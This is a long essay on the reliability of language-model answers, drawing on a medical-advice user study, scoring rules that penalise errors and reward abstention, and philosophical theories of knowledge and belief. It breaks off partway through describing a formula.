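A true output is useful only if it rules out some possibilities that matter to a decision and reaches someone who can understand it in time to use it. "Your package will arrive on one of the seven days of the week" is true but doesn't help anyone decide when to stay at home. Many other truths are ones nobody would have a reason to ask for, such as the number of commas in last year's tax forms. A correct answer in Finnish is useless to someone who reads only English, and a correct train time is useless after the train has left.

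A large experiment on medical advice measured how much can go wrong between a correct answer and a person's decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

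When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

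Bean and colleagues then examined where in the conversations the right answer was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. Some of the loss came from what users left out. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that lacked important information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous kind of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

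The rest of the loss came afterwards, when people often left a relevant condition the model had suggested out of their final answer. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

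The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and its models are more than two years old. Newer ones would probably name more of the conditions, and perhaps ask better questions when a user leaves something out. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher scores on medical tests would help actual users, and their comparisons give some reason for caution. In several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people had. The participants worked from a written description of somebody else's illness, which might have made them calmer or less attentive than real patients.

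### What sorting is worth

The participants needed a way to pick out the right conditions from the suggestions on the screen. The value of such sorting is easiest to see with simple numbers. Suppose that a model answers 90% of some class of questions correctly, that acting on a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, and that acting on a wrong one costs 9. A pharmacist might be in this position if a correct answer saved her a minute and a wrong one took nine to put right. If she acts on every answer, her average gain per question is

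0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

She would do as well without the model, even though it is nearly always right.

Now suppose she has a filter that stops 80% of the errors and, by mistake, 10% of the correct answers. When the filter stops an answer she ignores it, which gains and costs nothing. Of every 100 answers, 81 correct ones and 2 wrong ones get through, so her average gain is

0.81 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.81 − 0.18 = 0.63.

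The model is still right 90% of the time. To gain 0.63 without the filter, she would need one that was right roughly 96.3% of the time.

The filter raises her average gain only because it is more likely to stop an error than a correct answer. If she threw away half of the answers at random, her average gain would still be 0. If a wrong answer lost her nothing, the filter would lower her average gain from 0.9 to 0.81. With these percentages, the filter helps only when an error loses her more than 1.125, since it removes 8 errors and 9 correct answers out of every 100.

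Correspondence explains why each correct answer was useful and each wrong one harmful, but it doesn't fully explain the usefulness of the whole set. The set was useless to the pharmacist until she could tell which answers were true, and the number of true answers doesn't determine how well she can do that. More accurate models reduce the need for a filter but don't remove it. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, regardless of a model's size or search ability, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model can still avoid errors on such questions by abstaining.

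### Scoring that gives credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models penalize a wrong answer no more than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no points for "I don't know". Abstaining is therefore never the best choice on those nine, because even a wild guess has some chance of earning a point. A developer who trains a model to do well on these tests is training it to guess. The researchers compare the model to a student in an exam who has nothing to lose by writing something down.

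They propose that an error should cost points. Let a correct answer score 1, an error −L and an abstention 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, exactly when p > L/(1 + L). With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9, as in the pharmacist's case, at 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including older versions of the American SAT and India's entrance exam for engineering colleges.

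The ranking of models can depend on L. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong. The table gives each model's score per 100 questions under these penalties.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | above 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | above 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | above 90% | −651 | −212 |

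o4-mini is ahead only when errors cost nothing. At every other penalty in the table, both models do worse than a program that always replies "I don't know", which scores 0. The questions are harder than those most people ask, though. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most of them had to be ones on which GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had hallucinated.

Kalai and colleagues recommend an open rubric, meaning that the prompt itself states the scoring, because it would be unfair to judge a model by a penalty it wasn't told about. They would add to each question an instruction to answer only above a given level of confidence, and state how many points are deducted for a mistake. One model could then in principle score best under every penalty, by answering less often when the penalty is higher. Without that information, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others.

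The 2026 version of their work tests this on the full set of SimpleQA questions. The guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received the questions both without the scoring (a closed rubric) and with the scoring stated, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Answers given without the scoring cannot depend on the penalty, so the researchers collected them once and rescored them for each penalty. They also tried a filter that samples two answers to the same question and replaces them with "I don't know" if they are inconsistent. The experiment cost $2,779 in model fees, including those for GPT-4.1, which graded the answers.

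Kalai presented the results in a lecture at MIT in March 2026. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) wrote up the lecture in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, where they name the second model as GPT-5. The filter made the models abstain more and hallucinate less, but it also lowered the share of questions they answered correctly, because it discarded some right answers. Stating the rubric made all four models abstain more often. The filter raised the net score under the open rubric but lowered it under the closed one. The pharmacist example shows how this can happen, since the same filter raised her score from 0 to 0.63 when errors were heavily penalized and lowered it from 0.9 to 0.81 when they were not penalized. A developer whose model faces only tests that don't penalize errors has a reason to leave such a filter out.

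No single penalty for a wrong answer suits every use. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a wrong birthday, which may not matter in casual conversation but could be dangerous in a hospital that uses dates of birth to match patients to their treatment. The same false answer would deserve a different penalty in each case, and often only the user knows which one applies. Horokh and Rizzo also mention an evaluation Anthropic used in 2026 that gives 1 point for a correct answer and takes away 1 for a wrong one. Under that scoring, a model should guess whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, but guessing at those odds would be reckless for someone deciding how many people a lift can safely carry.

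All of these schemes penalize every error equally, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. An answer that gets a birthday wrong by one day loses as many points as one that is wrong by six months, although the first might be good enough for someone choosing when to send a card. Newtonian mechanics would also score badly under these schemes, because its predictions are only approximately correct.

### Scores in 2026

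Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a factual test called AA-Omniscience. The test gives points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. When the company launched the test in November 2025, the models with the most correct answers did not have the best overall scores, because they tended to guess rather than abstain.

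The same pattern appeared in a later 2026 ranking. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting had the most correct answers, 57%, but an overall score of only 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 26. GPT-5.5's score implies that it got about 37% wrong and left about 6% without a definite answer. At a penalty of 3 per error, the same answers would have scored 57 − 111 = −54, and at a penalty of 9, −276. The model might have abstained more and scored higher if the prompt had stated those penalties.

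Artificial Analysis separately reports a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one. The lowest rate at the launch was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. In the later ranking, the lowest was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20.

These scores are already somewhat out of date, since developers have released newer models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis also replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models score lower on the new version only because of this change, so the drop doesn't mean the models got worse. The company also compared 86 models' scores on its published and private questions. The scores differed by an average of only 0.2 points, which is some evidence that the models had not simply memorised the published questions.

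The research organisation Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's test, with the opposite instruction. To discourage models from abstaining, the prompt describes the task as a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. This is a sensible way to measure how often a model's best guess is correct. But it doesn't measure how well the model can tell its good guesses from its bad ones, which matters to someone like the pharmacist, who loses nine times as much from an error as she gains from a correct answer.

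## The difference between a correct answer and a reliable one

A person who guesses that Canberra is the capital of Australia can direct a traveller to the capital as well as someone who has looked it up. Socrates makes the same point in Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation), using the road to Larissa, a town in northern Greece. He says that a man who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road to take is as good a guide as a man who knows the way. Meno objects that right opinion, unlike knowledge, succeeds only some of the time. Socrates replies that a person whose opinion is always right will always be right, and Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than right opinion.

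Socrates explains that knowledge, unlike true opinion, stays in a person's mind. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend could move. An untied statue is worth little because it runs away. True opinions are valuable while they last, but they tend to leave until the person ties them down with "causal reasoning", which seems to mean working out why they are true. Then they become knowledge. Socrates thinks successful politicians such as Themistocles had only true opinions, and he compares them to soothsayers, who say many true things but know nothing of what they say.

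Meno's doubt still has supporters. Crispin Sartwell argued in 1992 that knowledge is simply true belief, and that a lucky guess falls short only because the guesser doesn't really believe the answer. In a survey by Fierro and colleagues, 52% of the computer scientists agreed with a definition of this kind, and 49% of the philosophers disagreed with it.

A language model can give different answers to the same question even though its weights stay the same. Asked for the capital of Australia, it may answer "Canberra" today and "Sydney" tomorrow, because programs often choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A small change in the question's wording can also change the answer. Someone who has received one correct answer therefore has reason to ask what, if anything, reliably connects that answer to the facts. Since the 1960s, philosophers have proposed several accounts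 of this connection that don't require the believer to understand why the belief is true.

### Justified but lucky

Philosophers used to think that justification was usually what made a true belief knowledge. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that it is not enough. In one of his two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't know it, because his own coins make it true and he was relying on Jones's.

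Gettier assumes that someone can be justified in believing a falsehood, such as that Jones will get the job, and that the justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from that belief. One could block the argument by insisting that only infallible evidence justifies a belief, but then people would know almost nothing they had read in an atlas.

A language model with a search tool could be in a similar position to Smith. Suppose a prankster publishes an official-looking list of the world's capitals in which he tries to replace each capital with another city in the same country. He wrongly thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, so he writes "Canberra". A system that finds the list and answers "Canberra" is correct and can cite a respectable-looking page, but its answer is correct only because the prankster made a mistake. If the user had asked about France, the same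 page might have led the system to answer "Lyon".

### Reliable processes

Another approach is to look at how a belief came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a turning point in 1979, when Alvin Goldman proposed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman wanted to define justification without using notions that presuppose it, such as reasonableness.

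The encyclopedia illustrates the idea with Arthur, who is justified in believing two claims from which a third follows, but who accepts the third only because he hopes it is true. Arthur has good reasons available, but they played no part in his belief, so the belief is not justified. What is wrong with wishful thinking, on Goldman's view, is that it often leads to false beliefs, as do guesswork and hasty generalisation. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. The measure of reliability is a truth ratio:

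truth ratio = number of true beliefs a process produces ÷ number of all beliefs it produces.

Goldman left vague what share of a process's beliefs must be true for the process to count as reliable. The share has to be well above 0.5 but can be less than 1, so a justified belief may still be false. It may cover only the beliefs the process actually produces, or also those it would produce in other possible situations.

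Many processes start from earlier beliefs, and even perfect reasoning can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. Goldman calls such a process conditionally reliable if it mostly gives true results when its inputs are true. Its conclusion is justified only if its inputs were justified too. A program that summarises web pages may be conditionally reliable, but its summary of the prankster's list will contain the prankster's errors. To assess the answer "Canberra", we would have to trace it back to something that did not depend on earlier beliefs. The chain might run from a reporter who saw the parliament sitting there, through her article and the model's training, to the answer on the screen.

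On the simplest reliabilist account of knowledge, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and a reliable process produced the belief. Ramsey suggested much the same in a note published in 1931, although he also required certainty. The prankster's list is a problem for this account. Looking things up on official-looking pages is fairly reliable, and in this case it led to the truth, so the resulting belief would count as knowledge. Reliabilists who want to avoid this add a condition that excludes luck.

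These definitions are all about beliefs. Applying them to a language model means treating its answers as if they were beliefs, and whether a model has beliefs is a separate question.

### Tracking and safety

Some philosophers ask what would have happened if things had been different. Robert Nozick argued in 1981 that a person who knows a claim p has a true belief that tracks the truth. He required two conditions, which philosophers now call sensitivity and adherence:

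- Sensitivity: if p were false, the person would not believe p.
- Adherence: if circumstances were slightly different but p were still true, the person would still believe p.

A working thermometer in a room at 20 °C behaves similarly. It would not read 20 °C if the temperature were different, and it would still read 20 °C if someone opened the curtains without changing the temperature. A broken thermometer stuck at 20 °C may give the right reading, but it would give the same reading in a colder room. When Nozick applied the conditions, he held fixed the method by which the person came to believe p.

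Volpe, in *Realism and the Epistemic Accessibility of Correspondence Truth*, uses a related idea to answer the old worry that nobody could find out whether a claim corresponds to reality. On his view, having access to reality means having true representations of it. Epistemic access also requires that they be true because of an ability to tell truth from falsehood among relevant alternatives. Sydney is clearly a relevant alternative to Canberra, but a perfect replica of Canberra secretly built in the desert probably isn't.

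Whether the answer "Canberra" is sensitive depends on how we imagine Canberra not being the capital. Australia's parliament met in Melbourne until 1927. If it had stayed there, many texts would name Melbourne as the capital, and a model trained on them would output "Melbourne". But if the parliament moved back to Melbourne tonight, a model without a search tool would still output "Canberra" tomorrow. We can apply Nozick's condition only after deciding which of these situations is closer to the actual one.

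Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended a different condition, safety. A person's belief that p is safe if p would be true were the person to believe it, which means roughly that the belief could not easily have been wrong. An overnight move of the capital raises a doubt about sensitivity but not safety, because such a move could not easily have happened. Safety seems closer to what users want. Most people would trust a model trained a year ago to name a capital, but not to say who is ahead in tonight's election count.

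### What a correct answer might depend on

When a model is right because of a frequent association, its reliability depends on which association it is. Suppose a model asked for a country's capital names the city people mention most often with that country. It will be right about France and Japan but wrong about Australia and Turkey. Its answer "Paris" is true but not sensitive, because the model would still answer "Paris" if the French government sat in Lyon and people still mentioned Paris most often.

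A model might learn only which city usually follows the words "the capital of France is". People write "Paris" there because Paris is the capital. If Lyon were the capital, they would write "Lyon", and the model would answer "Lyon" too. A model can therefore track the truth through word frequencies alone, provided the words depend on the facts in the right way. Nobody can tell from the answer "Paris" which association produced it, and whether a model's internal states reveal the difference is an empirical question.

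An answer can also be right by chance. Suppose that, when asked for Australia's capital, a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, "Sydney" 0.35 and "Melbourne" 0.25, and the program happens to pick "Canberra". The answer seems unsafe, because the same method would give a wrong answer 60% of the time. Yet it meets the safety condition taken literally, since Canberra is the capital in every situation that could easily have come about, and so the answer "Canberra" would be true in all of them. To exclude lucky draws, the condition has to cover the other answers that the same method could easily have given to the question.

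Developers can remove the randomness by making the model always pick the most probable token. This model would then answer "Canberra" every time. The answer is now stable, as Socrates wanted, but the method is no better at finding capitals. If the most probable token is wrong for another country, the model will repeat that error every time.

The Berlin and Hamburg example, in which rewording a sentence changed the model's answer, is a failure of adherence. Berlin was the correct answer to both wordings, but the model gave it for only one, so a test with a single wording could have missed the failure.

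Fierro and colleagues extend the test from rewordings of a claim to its consequences. In a small demonstration, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Their strictest definition of knowledge requires a model to accept everything that follows from a claim and nothing that contradicts it, so by that definition the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. A looser definition requires only that the claim lead to mostly correct predictions about relevant matters, and by that definition the model does know it. The looser definition seems more reasonable here, because nearly all mammals give birth to live young, and plenty of people who know that the platypus is a mammal would also say that mammals don't lay eggs.

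### Truths that could not have been false

Tracking and safety run into difficulties with mathematics. If a model says that 17 is prime, sensitivity requires that it would not have said so if 17 were not prime. But 17 is prime in every possible situation. On the standard logic for "if ... were" sentences, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, such a sentence is automatically true when its "if" part is impossible. Every correct answer about a necessary truth is therefore sensitive, however the model arrived at it. The literal safety condition is just as easy to meet, since no one can claim that 17 is prime and be wrong.

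A program that answered "prime" to every number would pass both tests. It would also pass adherence, because it would give that answer in any circumstances. Nozick relied on adherence to deal with necessary truths, and it excludes a program that flips a coin each time, but not one that always gives the same answer.

A better test is to change the question. Only 25 of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are prime, so a program that always answers "prime" has a truth ratio of 25% over that range. It gets 17 right but is wrong about 15, 16 and 18. The same approach works for other claims that could not have been false, such as the claim that LADDER has two D's. Since an evaluator can't check what the model would have said if LADDER had three D's, they can ask about other words instead.

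### Which process is being rated

If the reliability of an answer depends on the model's other answers, someone has to decide which ones to count. Suppose a model has answered 500 questions, and was right about 98 of 100 capitals but only 12 of 400 birthdays of little-known people. Twenty-five of the capitals are not the largest city in their country, and both of the model's mistakes about capitals were among those 25. "Canberra" was one of its correct answers, and each of the following descriptions applies to how the model produced it.

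| Description of the process | Correct answers | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a factual question | 110 of 500 | 22% |
| Naming a capital | 98 of 100 | 98% |
| Naming a capital that is not the largest city | 23 of 25 | 92% |
| Naming the capital of Australia | 1 of 1 | 100% |

So the same answer came from a very unreliable, a highly reliable or a perfect process, depending on how the process is described. The narrowest description also defeats the purpose of the theory. If the process is whatever led to this one answer, it is reliable whenever the answer is true, and even a lucky guess counts as reliable.

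Philosophers call this the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that without a principled way of choosing the description, reliabilism is "radically incomplete", as quoted by Erik Olsson. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, notes that process reliabilism rates a type of process, while sensitivity and safety rate the particular process behind one belief. But tracking and safety still require someone to specify the method, because Nozick held the method fixed, and the repaired version of safety covers the other answers the same method could easily have given.

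The right description seems to depend on the user's decision. A teacher who uses the model only to check capitals can rely on the 98% figure. A company that wants it to answer any customer question needs a figure for the mix of questions its customers send. A category is also useless unless people can recognise it before they know the answer. "Questions that the model gets right" has a truth ratio of 100%, but nobody could use it to decide whether to trust the next reply.

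This doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because the teacher and the company would judge the same answer, "Canberra", differently. If knowledge requires reliability, then either the answer is knowledge for one of them but not the other, or one of the descriptions must be correct regardless of their purposes.

### What the tie is worth

Even a perfect account of what ties down a true belief would not answer Meno's question of why knowledge is worth more than true belief. *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (Zagzebski, 2003) compares a true belief to a cup of espresso. Good espresso tastes the same whether or not the machine that made it is reliable. Likewise, a true belief seems no better for having a reliable source. Reliability is not good in itself either, since a tap can drip reliably.

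This is the swamping problem, so called because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, sets it out as an argument:

- Knowledge is reliably produced true belief.
- If a belief is true, its reliable production does not make it more valuable.
- Knowledge is therefore no more valuable than unreliably produced true belief.

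Most people think knowledge is more valuable, so the argument counts against the definition in the first line. Zagzebski argues that the problem extends to some theories that require reasons. Laurence BonJour, for example, wrote that justification is valuable only as a means to truth. If so, justification adds nothing once someone has reached the truth. Zagzebski's solution is to think of believing as similar to acting, rather than thinking of a belief as a product. An act is part of the person who performs it, and a good motive can make it better. She thinks a love of truth can make a true belief better in the same way.

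It isn't clear how this would apply to a language model. Part of the credit for the answer "Canberra" surely belongs to the people who wrote the training text. Fierro and colleagues found that 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists they surveyed agreed with a definition of knowledge based on intellectual virtue. They translate it as a requirement that only truthfulness motivates the model's belief, and say that nobody yet knows how to test for this. Research that tries to distinguish recalled facts from guesses might be a start.

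Alvin Goldman and Olsson proposed a reply in 2009 that keeps the simple definition. They accept that the particular belief is no better for its reliable source but deny that the conclusion follows. A person who has reliable knowledge is also in a position to get further true beliefs in the same way. Someone who has finished a good espresso has a reason to care about the machine if he will want another tomorrow. Olsson and Jönsson (2011), in *Kinds of Learning and the Likelihood of Future True Beliefs*, state the central claim as a comparison of two probabilities:

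In the reliabilist sense, a person knows something when they have a true belief produced by a reliable process. Someone who knows a proposition in this sense is more likely to have further true beliefs of a similar kind than someone who merely has a true belief in it.

Olsson illustrates the difference with a longer road to Larissa. The traveller has to choose correctly at three junctions, and a local man who offers to guide him gets the first one right. The traveller is better off if the guide used a map or a good memory than if the guide guessed. If a friend pointed out that the guide had only been lucky, the traveller would have good reason to hesitate before following him further.

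A numerical example shows how much this might be worth. Suppose a user has one of two sources, one right 95% of the time and the other 30%, and they are equally likely beforehand. She asks a question, checks the answer and finds it correct. The probability that she has the reliable source is now

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.475 / 0.625 = 0.76.

The probability that its next answer will be correct is

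0.76 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.722 + 0.072 = 0.794,

or about 0.79, compared with 0.625 before she asked anything. If the first answer had been wrong, the probability for the next would have fallen to about 0.34.

Goldman and Olsson's claim concerns the source she actually has, whether or not she can tell which it is. The first answer was correct either way, but the next has a 0.95 chance of being correct if her source is the reliable one and a 0.30 chance if it isn't. The difference grows when several answers have to be right. After getting the first junction right, Olsson's traveller would have a 90% chance of getting both remaining junctions right with the reliable guide, but only a 9% chance with the unreliable one. If he couldn't tell which guide he had, his chance would be about 71%.

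These calculations assume that the later questions are of the same kind as the first. A correct answer about a capital city would be poor evidence that the next answer, about a birthday, will be correct, so the generality problem comes up here too. Olsson also relies on four facts about the world that he thinks normally hold: similar problems recur, people still have the method they used before, they use it again if it caused no trouble, and a reliable method stays reliable. Someone who uses a language model for work will probably have similar questions tomorrow and go back to the same program. Its continued reliability is less certain, because developers replace models with new versions and facts change after training ends.

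Critics have found cases where reliability leads to fewer true beliefs. Christoph Jäger imagined a driver with a navigation device that is reliable but not especially good. If the driver had thought it was broken and guessed the first turning correctly, he would have stopped to buy a much better one and had more true beliefs on the rest of the journey. Olsson and Jönsson accept that this can happen, but answer that their claim is about what is likely in general. Something similar may happen to a person whose model is right 80% of the time, if that is just good enough that she never opens an atlas.

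Joachim Horvath objected that a person who forms one belief in an unreliable way usually still has reliable methods available, so her later beliefs needn't be less likely to be true. Olsson replied that someone who asks an unreliable witness today, when she could have looked for herself, will probably ask the same witness next time. That depends on whether her choice of method is a habit. Suppose a system has a search tool but answers from the model's weights instead and happens to be right. If it tends to skip the search on questions of this kind, its next answers are at risk of being wrong. If it skips the search only rarely and roughly at random, the lucky answer gives little reason to doubt the next ones.

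A reliable source that gave a false answer would also be likely to give true ones in future. Olsson responds that the true answer still has the value of being true, and that people are less likely to use a source again after a noticeable failure. He says knowledge has "indicator value", like a medical test result that is welcome because it indicates good health without causing it. This seems right about test results, but it puts most of the extra value in future answers. A person who has already confirmed the one answer she needed, and will never ask the source anything again, gains nothing from its reliability.

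The swamping argument starts from a belief that is already true, but most users reading a new reply from a model have not confirmed that it is. The source's reliability therefore affects whether they should act on the reply. The pharmacist in the earlier example loses nine times as much from an error as she gains from a correct answer, so she should act on a source that is right 95% of the time and ignore one that is right 30% of the time, even when both happen to be right.

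### Whether reliability is enough

Beddor (2026) notes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that reliabilism is still one of the leading theories of justification. If a model's answer counts as a belief, a simple reliabilist would accept that the model knows the capital of Australia, provided that "naming capitals" is the right description of the process that produced the answer. The same model would not know a birthday it guessed correctly. A process is reliable when most of the answers it produces are true, so reliability also depends on correspondence with reality. On this view, a justified true answer differs from a merely true one only in that most other answers like it are also true.

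Reliabilists are externalists about justification, because they hold that facts outside a person's awareness, such as how often her eyesight misleads her, can make her beliefs justified. Internalists require reasons she can find by reflection. BonJour argued for internalism in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. One day he suddenly believes, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks Norman is not justified, because he is aware of no reason for his belief.

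A language model's bare answer of "Canberra" looks rather like Norman's belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reliabilist reply is that people judge beliefs by comparing their sources with mental lists of good and bad ones, and clairvoyance resembles the bad ones. This explains why people are reluctant to credit Norman's belief, without conceding that he lacks anything but a familiar source. It would also explain why two people might disagree about the same answer from a model, if one thinks of the model as a reference book and the other thinks of it as a gossip.

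Another internalist argument keeps the believer the same and changes the world. Suppose an evil demon deceives people whose experiences are exactly like ours. Their senses are unreliable, but they seem just as reasonable as we are in believing that there are tables and trees. Two identical language models could differ in a similar way. One was trained on our text. The other was trained in a world where every country had a different capital, on text that liars had invented and that happened to match ours word for word. The two models would have the same weights and give the same answers, but only ours would be reliable. An internalist would say that they are equally well justified, if either is justified at all. Some reliabilists reply that "reliable" has two readings, since the other model's process is unreliable in its own world but would be reliable in ours.

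In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) accepts that models transmit information reliably but holds that only internalist justification produces knowledge. A person meets this standard by understanding why a claim counts as true or, failing that, by consistently evaluating the reliability of its source. Hila argues that models have no such justification for their outputs and that they pass on information whose basis people established earlier. His main worry is that users may stop trying to understand things if they can always get the correct answer without the effort.

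A model can give reasons when asked. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3 to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals. It defined a mammal, listed the features platypuses share with other mammals, and added that they lack some of the usual ones. The researchers checked the steps and concluded that the model met the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

The case of Arthur shows why this might not be enough. He had good reasons for his belief, but he did not hold it for those reasons. Similarly, an explanation that a model writes after giving an answer might be correct but unrelated to how the model reached the answer. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning could affect the answer, although someone would still have to show that it did. An internalist who asks for accessible reasons will want the reasons the answer is actually based on.

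The user may have such reasons even if the model does not. Suppose the pharmacist has checked a thousand of the model's answers about standard doses against a reference book and found three mistakes. She can cite that record as her reason for accepting the next answer. That would meet Hila's requirement that she evaluate the reliability of her source. If the dose is correct and she was not just lucky, an internalist could agree that she knows it while denying that the model did.

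## Whether something without beliefs can know

An atlas names the capital of Australia correctly, and its publisher has a reliable process for getting capitals right, but few people would say that the atlas knows anything. The obvious explanation is that it has no beliefs. The same reasoning applies to language models. If knowledge requires belief and language models have no beliefs, then they have no knowledge, however often they are right. Anyone who thinks that a model knows the capital has to reject one of these premises, and philosophers have attacked both.

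### What a belief would have to be

Theories of belief mostly belong to one of two traditions. Interpretationists hold that a person believes something if attributing the belief to her makes the best sense of her behaviour. If Dana took a train to Canberra to see parliament, they would say that she believed parliament was there, since that belief best explains what she said and did. Representationalists also require her to have an internal state that represents parliament as being in Canberra and helps to cause her behaviour.

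Interpretation needs rules because, as Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs*, any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. A quiz contestant who answers "Sydney" may believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, or may believe it is Canberra and want to lose. Wilder proposes comparing a system with a rational agent and asking what that agent ought to believe in the same circumstances. People never fully meet this standard either, so an occasional lapse by a model doesn't show that it has no beliefs.

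Representationalists need a way to recognise the right kind of internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions. Applied to the Australian example, they come to roughly this:

- Accuracy: the state mostly separates true claims from false ones, so it marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true.
- Coherence: the state respects logic. If it gives that claim a probability of 0.9, it gives the claim's negation 0.1.
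- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, such as capitals, chemistry and birthdays.
- Use: the model's output depends on the state.

An internal state can meet one condition for belief without being a belief. Suppose a model has an internal marker for how often people write a sentence. The marker would be accurate about capitals, because people usually write the right ones, but wrong about popular misconceptions, so a test of uniformity across subjects could show that it doesn't track truth. A state that was accurate on every subject but had no effect on what the model writes would not be much like a belief either.

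None of the four conditions mentions consciousness, so a philosopher who thinks believing is a conscious act of assent could accept that a model meets all four and still deny that it believes anything.

### How far models meet the conditions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein assess language models against existing theories of the mind. They argue that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires through some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, and they look for evidence of both in the models.

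Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions on representation from the literature. The internal states must carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection, as an animal's senses come from evolution. They think that language models meet all five. Some of the evidence comes from Othello-GPT, where probes misjudged only 1.7% of the squares on the model's board, and changing the internal board changed its moves. Other experiments found that models represent colours and directions in a way that shares their real structure. Training provides the selection, because it keeps adjustments that improve performance.

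Goldstein and Levinstein reach a much weaker conclusion about action. A belief explains an action only together with a desire, so a system with beliefs should behave as though it has fairly stable goals. They find the data inconclusive, although models playing games sometimes behave this way. They also apply questions about representation mainly to the network, and questions about action mainly to the chatbot that developers build on it.

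Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that because models can answer questions and make suggestions, they have beliefs and desires. But whether models do answer questions is itself in dispute, since a sceptic will say that they only produce text that looks like an answer.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked for evidence in models' choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. The drugs were each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither drug was better on every attribute. The model had to choose the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. They tested four models, each in two settings, one of which used more written reasoning.

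They then fitted a simple formula to each model's choices. Let p be the probability that the model chooses option A, and let d₁ to d₄ be the number of levels by which A is better than B on each attribute. The formula is

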